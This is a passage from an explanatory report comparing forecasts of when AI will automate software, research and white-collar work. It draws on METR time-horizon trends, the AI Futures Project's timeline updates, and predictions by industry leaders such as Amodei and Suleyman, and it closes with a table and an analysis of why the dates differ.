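| Month, 50% | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Month, 80% | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Year, 80% | January 2030 | August 2032 |

On the faster trend, the 50% horizon doubles every 129 days. A working month is about four times as long as a working week, so the horizon reaches a month two doublings, or roughly nine months, after it reaches a week. The 80% dates come later because models achieve 80% success only on much shorter tasks. The last model in the data, from April 2026, had a horizon of 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%.

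For month-long tasks at 50% success, the interval around the faster trend runs from April 2027 to February 2028. The slower trend's date, November 2028, is well outside it. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which models the fit includes, not for errors in METR's tasks or the choice of starting year. The dates for 80% success, September 2028 and August 2030, also come from two different fits and are not the ends of a margin of error.

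Malo and colleagues also fitted a line to frontier models from 2023 and 2024 and compared it with eight later models. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, typically 3.6 times as long, which is about eight months of progress at the later pace. A forecast based on that line in early 2025 would therefore have given dates that were too late. But a single jump in ability could have put all eight models above the line, so the result doesn't show that progress will keep speeding up. Changes in the mix of tasks may also have contributed.

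The first date in the table is close. In November, METR reported a time horizon of up to 27 hours on its newer tasks. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 40 hours in late January 2027, about a month later than on the faster trend. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed.

Malo and colleagues call their dates an extrapolation, not a forecast, because passing a test task is different from delivering software that keeps working. Their example is Craft, a suite of 12 open-source programs meant to replace products such as Photoshop and Excel. Its developers and their AI agents wrote 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days, but the typical program is 50% ready for real work, according to the project's own roadmaps. US software publishers employed 653,000 people in August 2026, only slightly below their 2022 peak of 664,000.

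Forecasters can also extrapolate AI companies' revenue, which has the advantage that customers usually pay only for work they find useful. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. At the eightfold yearly rate that Todd calculated for early 2026, it would reach that level almost two years sooner. The AI Futures Project gives this method some weight but notes that revenue trends change often and that nobody knows how much revenue human-level AI would correspond to.

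### The AI Futures Project's forecasts since *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027.

Some news articles later reported that the group had delayed its prediction by several years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says these articles compared two different statistics, the most likely year and the median. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

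The next table gives median dates for AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost any intellectual work. Eli Lifland also co-wrote the scenario.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row subtracts about 18 months, the shift reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Growth had been faster on METR's revised tasks, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued at that pace. Cotra raised her forecast too much after the Opus 4.6 result.

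Kokotajlo's older forecasts moved even more. His median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. In November 2023, he gave 2027 as his median for when AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. He has a better record of predicting the course of events than of predicting dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls his 2021 essay on the years ahead a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", although the blog's author also helped write *AI 2027*.

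The group has compared events with its scenario as well. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70% to 90%. They also gave separate dates for an "automated coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding:

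| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their favourite simple method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the speed-up beyond 1 (no effect) doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an automated coder:

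months remaining = doubling time × log₂((final speed-up − 1) / (current speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a final speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. The current speed-up is hard to measure. METR found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thought understated the effect, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to September 2027.

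The forecasts changed again on November 10, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

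They estimate from METR's assessment that AI's own contribution is making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Most of their simple extrapolations from this and similar evidence predict the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement among these extrapolations is weaker support than it looks, because much of the evidence comes from one company, and some of it is based on employees' own reports. Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data, quoted by Mowshowitz, also predicts nearly full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027.

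In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive model. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame their model but could not find what was wrong with it.

The forecast assumes that AI will first take over AI research and then quickly improve at everything else. A bottleneck in AI research would therefore be strong evidence against it. Poor results on today's office tasks are only weak evidence, because the forecast hardly depends on AI's current scores in law or accounting.

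### Anson Ho's forecast for his own work

Ho based his forecast on three tasks from his job at Epoch AI, all of which AI failed in February 2026. For each task, he estimated the date by which AI would have an even chance of solving it, and these dates fell between late 2027 and early 2029. Hong and colleagues summarise Ho as expecting that, by the end of the decade, AI would no longer fail all the tasks.

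This is a much smaller claim than a date for automating his job. If each of the three tasks had a 50% chance of being solved by early 2029, and those chances were independent, AI would have only a 12.5% chance of solving all three by then. The chances are probably linked, because one better model could solve several tasks at once, but the date for a whole job will still usually be later than the dates for its parts.

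His forecast has held up so far. He gave each task a 5% to 10% chance for 2026, so if the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one success is at most about 27%. In October, no model met Epoch AI's standard on its newer set of tasks.

### What Amodei and Suleyman predicted

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his best-known prediction in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 28, 2025). According to the article, he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% "in the next one to five years". This is a paraphrase, so his exact wording is unknown. The prediction concerns job losses between May 2026 and May 2030.

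The article quotes Amodei directly on an earlier step. He expected that in "as little as a couple of years or less", or by about May 2027, companies would move from AI that helps with a job to AI that does it.

US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by July 2027. However, hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI had weakened, and Amodei was most worried about entry-level workers. These figures count against the early part of Amodei's range but are weak evidence about 2030. Unemployment would have to more than double by then for his prediction to come true.

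In May 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was changing how he described AI's effect on jobs. Amodei now suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. Employment would then fall unless customers bought ten times as much. In June, Amodei returned to his warning and argued that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology.

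Fortune (2025) reported in June 2025 that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted the number of white-collar workers would fall within two to five years, even if AI progress stalled. The prediction depends on employers making fuller use of existing AI, not on any trend in test scores. Douglas did not say how large the fall would be, so a small fall with another cause would be hard to distinguish from the one he predicted.

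Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, gave a shorter deadline in a February 2026 interview with the Financial Times. He said he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, and said that most of their computer tasks would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", which means between February and August 2027. The prediction is about tasks, so it could come true without job losses.

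In June, Microsoft AI's CEO said that AI would automate mundane tasks but would not take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months, according to Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, describes this as a retreat. His statement about jobs doesn't contradict what he said in February, but "mundane tasks" covers much less than most professional tasks.

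The columnist Sarah O'Connor, in *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* (The Straits Times, 2026), calls the February prediction profoundly incorrect. She argues that such forecasts underestimate what other people's jobs involve. This is a strong argument against the claim that AI will replace whole jobs, but a weaker one against the claim that it will automate most of their tasks.

The deadline for at least one leader's prediction has passed. According to Axios, Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would probably have AI that year that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer". By the end of 2025, the best model on METR's tests succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people about five hours. Whether this fulfils the prediction depends on how "a sort of mid-level engineer" is defined.

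### The projections side by side

| Source | Made | Event | Bar | Predicted date | Evidence | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malo and colleagues | October 2026 | AI completes month-long software tasks | 50% success | September 2027 or November 2028 | Fitted trend: METR's time horizons | Not due; horizons near the faster trend |
| Malo and colleagues | October 2026 | Same | 80% success | September 2028 or August 2030 | Fitted trend: METR's time horizons | Not due |
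| Mertens and colleagues | July 2026 | AI completes 88–97% of text tasks | Usable without edits | 2030 | Fitted trend: workers' ratings | Not due; no models after August 2025 tested |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | Better than top experts | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Judgment: mainly METR's assessment of Anthropic | Not due |
| Ho | February 2026 | AI does each of three tasks from his job | He would use the result | 50% chance by late 2027 to early 2029 | Judgment: his own test | Not due; AI still failing other Epoch tasks |
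| McCrory | July 2026 | AI causes no noticeable rise in unemployment | None stated | Until July 2027 | Judgment: US labour data | Not due |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | AI does most white-collar computer tasks | "Fully automated" | February to August 2027 | Leader's statement | Not due; he narrowed it in June |
| Amodei | May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappear | Unemployment of 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Leader's statement | Unemployment at 4.2% in June 2026 |
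| Douglas | June 2025 | Fewer white-collar workers | None stated | June 2027 to June 2030 | Researcher's statement | Not due |

### Why the dates differ

Most of these dates are compatible because they refer to different events. AI could do most office tasks by August 2027, as Suleyman predicted, and unemployment could stay low until then, as McCrory expects. Entry-level jobs could still disappear by 2030.

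Whether a prediction has come true can depend as much on the standard AI must meet as on the event predicted. If "human-level" means matching professionals in blind comparisons, Suleyman's prediction had arguably come true by April 2026, when GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval. If it means producing work that a client would accept, the Remote Labor Index is a closer measure, although it contains mostly design and multimedia work. Its scores would reach 50% in January 2027 if extended in log-odds, just before Suleyman's period begins, or in March 2028 if extended in a straight line in percentage points, seven months after it ends. By Epoch AI's standard for its own staff, AI passed no tasks in the October test.

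The dates from Malo and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how much the bar and the trend each contribute, because they all come from the same data. The earliest is December 2026, for week-long tasks at 50% success on the faster trend. The latest is August 2032, for year-long tasks at 80% success on the slower trend. The gap is 68 months, and the way it divides depends on which change comes first:

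| Order | Longer tasks and higher success rate | Slower trend |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the bar, then switch trends | 37 months | 31 months |
| Switch trends, then raise the bar | 57 months | 11 months |

The harder target accounts for 54% to 84% of the gap. A slower trend delays the date for the easiest target by 11 months and the date for the hardest by 31 months.

Forecasters disagree about the trend even when they predict the same event. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same definition of an automated coder, but their medians were 26 months apart. Their dates for a 90% chance were 40 years apart, because Lifland gave much more weight to the possibility that progress would stall. The dates also depend on which event is being forecast. In January, Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at almost everything was about three years later than for an automated coder.

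Forecasters disagree most about whether AI will keep speeding up its own development. Malo's and Mertens's teams fitted curves that extrapolate from past growth without modeling this feedback loop, whereas Lifland and colleagues expect it to bring full automation much sooner. Anthropic once predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance. According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment surprised its own team, which had not expected a substantial speed-up.

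The November forecast for a superhuman researcher also assumes that developers don't deliberately slow down, although Lifland and colleagues urge them to do so. If companies or governments followed this advice, a superhuman researcher could arrive later than predicted even if the forecasters were right about how fast AI could have improved.
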